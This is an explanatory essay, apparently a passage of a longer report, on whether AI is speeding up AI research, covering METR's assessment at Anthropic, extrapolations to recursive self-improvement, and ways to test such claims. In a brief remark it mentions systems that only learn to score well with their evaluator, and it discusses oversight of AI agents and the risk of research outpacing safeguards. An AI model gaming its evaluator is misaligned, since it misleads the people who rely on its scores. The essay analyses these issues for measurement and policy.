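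Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, the typical expert surveyed for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the typical superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Effective compute is how much more computation the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These are different events, since full automation could come without a tripling. Clark also had nine more months of evidence and inside knowledge of a leading company.

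### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

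On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which the team used, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds at least as much uncertainty as statistical noise. The team judged that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

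When the team included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The result also relies partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

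METR tentatively judged that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. That judgement counts against an earlier suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview might be temporary because Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computation.

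Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. METR's account is more credible because it disclosed both facts, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement on the 80 per cent.

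Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In August 2026 it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of that report. Both figures come from Anthropic's data, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that METR did not reach its result by choosing an unusual method.

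### From twice as fast to ten times as fast

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve more than twice as fast. Suppose training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling that pace would mean growing 12 × 12, or 144-fold, in a year. If training computation still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to contribute the remaining factor of 36, which means their efficiency must double about 3.3 times as often as before. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, and widens the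 range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.

Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and computing power is fixed, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour. She describes this as ten days of work for every day that passes outside the company, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up.

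If better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who build it, the acceleration compounds. Superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person, would arrive within a year under what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

However, the estimate of tenfold labour is sensitive to the initial speed-up, because each step of the calculation magnifies its input. If we start from the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found with all developers included, algorithms need to improve only 1.9 times as fast as before, and the labour needed, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, falls from about 11-fold to 3.6-fold.

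The calculation also assumes that Anthropic didn't give its researchers more computing power for experiments than past growth would have provided. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Tripling the speed of research would then take three times the labour and three times the computing power, instead of nine times the labour. By Greenblatt's exponents, 45 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI would come from the extra computing power, which would reduce AI's share of the total acceleration from 80 per cent to 44.

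Tadepalli infers the extra computing from the incentive and has no record of how Anthropic used its chips. Chips are scarce, so the company may not have had as many as it wanted. How much credit goes to AI and how much to the extra chips is also partly a matter of accounting, since without AI there might not have been enough good experiments to run on those chips. But if a loop needs ever more chips to keep going, the chip supply limits its speed, and Cotra's extrapolation would be too fast.

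The self-reported figure of 12 is weak support for the calculated figure of 10, because workers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much, though the tools have improved since. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered even a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

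The biggest problem is that one speed-up can't show whether another will follow. In the returns model, a single jump in research effort speeds up progress for a while, but the growth rate then falls back as ideas get harder to find, unless effort keeps rising fast enough. A year of doubled progress could therefore be either a temporary burst or the start of a runaway process. To tell which, we would need to see whether the next gain in capability raises research speed as much as the last one did.

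### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates how much the rise in code overstates the speedup in research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI doesn't speed up their thinking, writing or meetings, an eightfold rise in code multiplies their total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, so with Greenblatt's exponents it goes about 1.8 times as fast. The last row below takes this calculation one step further, again assuming that training computation grows fourfold a year and that algorithms used to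 improve threefold.

| What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8-fold |
| A researcher's total output | 2.8-fold |
| Research on algorithms | 1.8-fold |
| Overall progress in capability | 1.3-fold |

Even the 2.8 may be too high. In one METR experiment, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and a researcher's output roughly doubles. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of how all of a project's tasks depend on one another.

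But the extra code must have some value. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who spent half their time coding could have used at most twice as much code, and would have had no reason to produce eight times as much. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents raise a researcher's output about 2.5-fold. A 1.3-fold speed-up in overall progress is at the low end of METR's range for October. The difference may come from newer models, help with work other than coding, or more chips for experiments. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration.

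Writing code faster helps only if researchers choose the right experiments. Anthropic compared its models' next steps with its researchers' wrong turns. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in that comparison is weak evidence about how well models make such choices. The comparison covered 129 selected cases, so chance alone could shift each percentage by about eight points.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker model's supervision. Success was measured by how much of the performance gap they closed between a strong model trained by the weak one and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people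 chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. This is strong evidence that agents can search well for a result that someone can score, but much weaker evidence about whether they can decide which results are worth having.

Anthropic replies that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, research could accelerate a good deal while people still choose its direction. Their attention would then limit how fast research could go, as Lambert argues.

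### Faster progress in what?

METR's figure covers benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. A model with a higher score solves more problems, which is a real improvement in reasoning. But the index doesn't measure calibration, consistency or willingness to drop a bad idea. A lab could double its rate of progress on the index while these qualities improved no faster than before, or got worse.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could last. They separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and the loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI that kept getting better at making training code efficient could keep the loop going without getting better at diagnosing patients or judging arguments. They expect acceleration to come first in software, mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check.

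Part of the speed-up may come from more resources, like extra thinking time for a chess program, rather than from better reasoning. One Anthropic employee says that people currently have the ideas, while models implement and test them about ten times faster. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take will find a good one sooner, even if the ideas are no better. This becomes an improvement in reasoning if the researcher, or the next model, learns from the results to choose better ideas.

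A narrow loop, in which an AI searches only for higher benchmark scores, could still produce broad gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the AI might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while in use. This would help in subjects that no benchmark covers, including those where examples are scarce and people have so far had the advantage.

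## How to test a claim about the speed of improvement

A claim that AI is improving twice or fifty times as fast as before may refer to benchmark scores, lines of code or better methods of learning, and each would mean something different. Eight questions help a reader work out what the evidence for such a claim shows.

1. What improved? The answer should name something that another person could measure again, such as the share of probability problems a system gets right.
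2. Per unit of what? Hours, examples and dollars can put the same two learners in opposite orders.
3. Compared with what? The baseline might be a novice, an expert, science as a whole or natural selection, but it should be doing the same job.
4. Who did the improving? If people chose the changes, the system improved but didn't improve itself.
5. What judged the result? A good mark proves little if the learner can influence the judge or shares its faults.
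6. Does the gain hold on tasks the learner has not seen?
7. Does the gain last, and do further rounds add to it?
8. What did it cost in total, including failed attempts and the work of the people involved?

A claim can fail several of these and still be true in a narrower form.

The choice of baseline alone can reverse a result. Anthropic's judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's next step in 64 per cent of cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If a week of research contained equal numbers of both kinds of case, the judge would prefer the model's step about 42 per cent of the time, but nobody has measured the real mix.

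### Whether the next improvement takes less work

Recursive self-improvement needs a stricter test, because a system can produce a series of better successors even if each one takes more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from October, uses "grasp" for what a system can achieve with a given amount of work and "grind" for success through sheer quantity of work. A chess expert who sees the right move almost at once has a better grasp of the position than a novice who finds it after long calculation.

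Producing a better system is also a task, so a system can have a better or worse grasp of it. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions. The old system must have helped to produce the new one, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the new one came about. The new system must also be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. In simplified form, the test for less work is

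w(new system, q) < w(old system, q)

where w is the least work a system needs to make an improvement of size q. Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that produced it, because reaching a fixed standard can get easier while making further progress gets harder.

Whether a result counts as recursive gain can depend on what "comparable improvement" means. Suppose a system gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and uses 100 units of work to build a successor that gets 10 wrong. The successor then uses 80 units to build one that gets 5 wrong. This is recursive gain if a comparable improvement means halving the errors, but not if it means removing ten, because the successor removed only five. Anyone claiming recursive gain should therefore choose how to measure improvement before seeing the results.

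Recursive gain can also be ordinary. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program looks for words in an unsorted catalogue by repeatedly dividing the entries into two groups. It keeps both groups, so later searches can start from partly sorted entries, and each round takes less work than the last. If an improvement of fixed size first takes 100 steps, it can become easier at most 99 times, from 100 steps down to one. A longer run of recursive gains requires larger improvements or more outside information.

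Sunehag counts human and machine work separately, since one can fall while the other rises. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 researcher hours and a million chip hours, and the next takes 500 researcher hours and three million chip hours. A company with 100 researcher hours and 500,000 chip hours available each day needs at least ten days for the first improvement and six for the second. The second is faster and takes half the human work, but it takes three times the machine work, and its speed is limited by chips instead of staff.

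Adding agents can have a similar effect. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's results on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If all the agents worked at the same speed without pauses, the team of sixteen would finish in about a quarter of the time one agent would take, at about four times the cost.

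### Fair tests of a method of improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, compares studies by whether they used independent tests, controlled the resources, checked for transfer to other tasks, and followed the system over many rounds. Independent tests guard against a system that has only learned to score well with its evaluator. Controlling resources means giving the old and new versions the same budget. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) explains that matching the starting systems and the amount of search separates the benefit of a change from the benefit of trying more things.

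A test needs to cover many rounds of improvement because early gains can reverse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which this happened. It also cites work in which a model kept its behaviour but lost some of the knowledge behind it, a loss that a test of behaviour alone would miss.

Wu and colleagues find that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has yet shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates. METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with this, because people still directed the research and one speed-up can't show that others will follow.

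A better successor doesn't prove that the method of improvement has become better, because the successor may simply have had a stronger starting point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with machines that act in the physical world, gives a way to separate the two. Researchers apply the old and new methods to the same learner, with the same budget, and test the results on unseen tasks. They then compare the gains:

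ΔG = (score after new method − starting score) − (score after old method − starting score)

Suppose a learner starts at 50. If the old method raises its score to 60 and the new one raises it to 64, ΔG is 4. But if the old method lowers the score to 42 and the new one to 47, ΔG is 5 even though both did harm. The new method must therefore also raise the score above its starting point. Researchers should repeat the comparison and report the uncertainty, since a few runs may be too few to tell two methods apart, as happened with AIDE².

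### What governments could watch

Tests like these need access to the systems, which governments and the public mostly lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses what evidence would help them in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026. AISI warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks and develop safeguards. In some projects AI systems already propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By AISI's account, one important sign would be AI taking over that priority-setting and judgment, because the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of systems shapes the next.

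Companies could publish some of the necessary figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic gives its own current figures and plans to let outside evaluators check them. These measures help to show who made an improvement and what resources it took, but not whether the next improvement took less work. To show that, a company would also have to publish how many human hours and how much computation went into gains of a stated size. It might refuse in order to avoid helping competitors, which is why Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

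CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the same data may not settle a disagreement about the future of AI research, because the two sides also make different assumptions about how that research works. Suppose AI's share of the work rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Someone who expects runaway progress will think full automation is close, while someone who expects bottlenecks will reply that if people still do the last tenth at their old speed, the whole job can't go more than ten times as fast. It would be more useful to measure the work needed for each further improvement, because one side expects it to rise and the other expects it to fall.

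### A 52-fold speed-up

Two examples show how to use the eight questions. The first is Anthropic's code-speed test, in which models speed up a small AI training program. The speedup rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview eleven months later. The second is the popular claim that AI did in decades what took evolution millions of years.

| Question | Code-speed test | Decades against millions of years |
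|---|---|---|
| What improved? | Pass: skill at speeding up one program | Fail: the claim names no particular ability |
| Per unit of what? | Partial: dates for the models, but no working time | Pass: calendar years |
| Compared with what? | Partial: a person's time to reach 4-fold | Fail: selection was not doing the same job |
| Who did the improving? | Fail: the test doesn't separate people's work from AI's | Fail: people did most of it |
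| What judged the result? | Pass: a timer and fixed checks | Fail: tests for AI, offspring for evolution |
| Unseen tasks? | Fail: the same task for every model | Fail: no common test |
| Lasting gains over several rounds? | Partial: better models, but no test of successors | Partial: both accumulated gains, at no stated rate |
| Total cost? | Fail: no cost given | Fail: leaves out evolution's and culture's contribution to AI |

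The code-speed test is good evidence of rapid progress on a narrow task. If the original program took 100 minutes, Opus 4 would cut that to about 33 and Mythos Preview to just under two. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

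The comparison with people is weaker. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up, but could do better with more time. Mythos Preview's score is 13 times as high, but without its working time and computing costs, we can't say how much faster or cheaper it was than the researcher. We also don't know how much human programmers improved over the same eleven months, so we can't compare rates of improvement.

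Success at this task also doesn't guarantee success at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one that people had just published and that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved at most 15 per cent of its gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These are early results from a single technique, so the figure may not hold for others. But this test is closer to what recursive self-improvement would require, since the models had to find the idea as well as carry it out.

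Anthropic could test for recursive gain by giving the old and new models equal budgets and asking each to improve an AI system. It would then have to check whether the improved system made the next improvement with less work. The current test always starts from the original slow program, so later models never have to do the harder work of improving earlier models' results.

### Decades against millions of years

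The popular claim about evolution includes a unit, but the ratio depends on the starting point. AI research is about 70 years old. AI was about seven million times as fast as evolution if we count the 500 million years over which nervous systems evolved, and about 93,000 times as fast if we count only the six or seven million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Neither starting point is obviously right, because the claim doesn't specify which ability AI and evolution both produced.

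Suppose we choose language as the ability to compare. Models learned it from text that people with evolved brains wrote, so the AI side of the comparison already includes evolution's work. And the millions of years evolution took don't measure how fast selection can go, because its maximum speed probably wasn't what held brains back.

We can still make the narrower claim that people took about 70 years to build machines that match them at many mental tasks, using brains and knowledge that evolution and culture had already supplied. That is a remarkable achievement, but we can't use it to calculate the ratio between AI's rate of improvement and evolution's.

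### An experiment on reasoning itself

An experiment could measure improvement in reasoning directly by giving people and AI systems the same feedback on the same reasoning errors. Researchers would write new problems around perhaps six errors, such as overconfidence, honouring sunk costs and mistaking correlation for cause. A first test would identify errors that both groups still make. A second test would set the baseline, because learners chosen for a low first score will usually score higher the next time by chance alone.

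Each learner would then work through 40 problems. Half the people, chosen at random, would see the right answer and a short explanation after each problem, and the rest would get no feedback. Each AI system would go through both conditions, starting from an identical copy each time. Some would keep written notes, while others would have their internal numbers adjusted by training on the feedback.

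Researchers would need about 230 people per group at the final test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the average for debiasing courses. If a third of participants dropped out, they would need to start with about 350 per group. To learn about AI in general, they would need to test many different models, because a thousand copies of one model would provide evidence mainly about that model.

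The final test would include new problems of the same kind, problems from other subjects, and a longer task that never mentions bias. It would also include cases where the usual mistake is the right answer. For example, past spending matters if a company gets its deposit back only by finishing the project. A learner that had only been taught to reverse its answers would get these cases wrong. The researchers would set the marking rules in advance and not tell the markers whether a person or a machine wrote each answer.

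People would take this test three months after the feedback. Waiting wouldn't test an AI system in the same way, because a stored file doesn't fade with time. The researchers should instead train the model on unrelated material, or start a new session with only its saved notes, and then test it again.

The net correction is the fall in errors with feedback minus the fall without it. In an invented example, people's error rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent with feedback and from 40 to 36 per cent without it, while a model's falls from 40 to 22 per cent with feedback and doesn't change without it. The net correction is 6 percentage points for people and 18 for the model, so the model gains three times as much from the same 40 problems. A fair claim of "three times as fast" would need to specify these error rates and the number of problems.

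Equal feedback removes one of AI's main practical advantages, its ability to work through millions of examples, so a second version of the experiment should allow equal time and a third equal money. The ranking might change, as it did for AlphaZero and the grandmaster. Researchers can't include natural selection itself, but they could imitate it by randomly changing copies of a model and keeping those with the highest total scores, without using information about which answers were wrong. This would show how much a learner gains from seeing its individual mistakes.

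The experiment could also test whether improvement builds on itself. After each round, people and AI systems would write a lesson of fixed length for new learners with matched starting scores. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests a similar test, in which systems produce learning procedures and researchers try them on matched learners. If a group's lessons corrected more errors each round for the same amount of work by writers and learners, that group would be getting better at improving reasoning.
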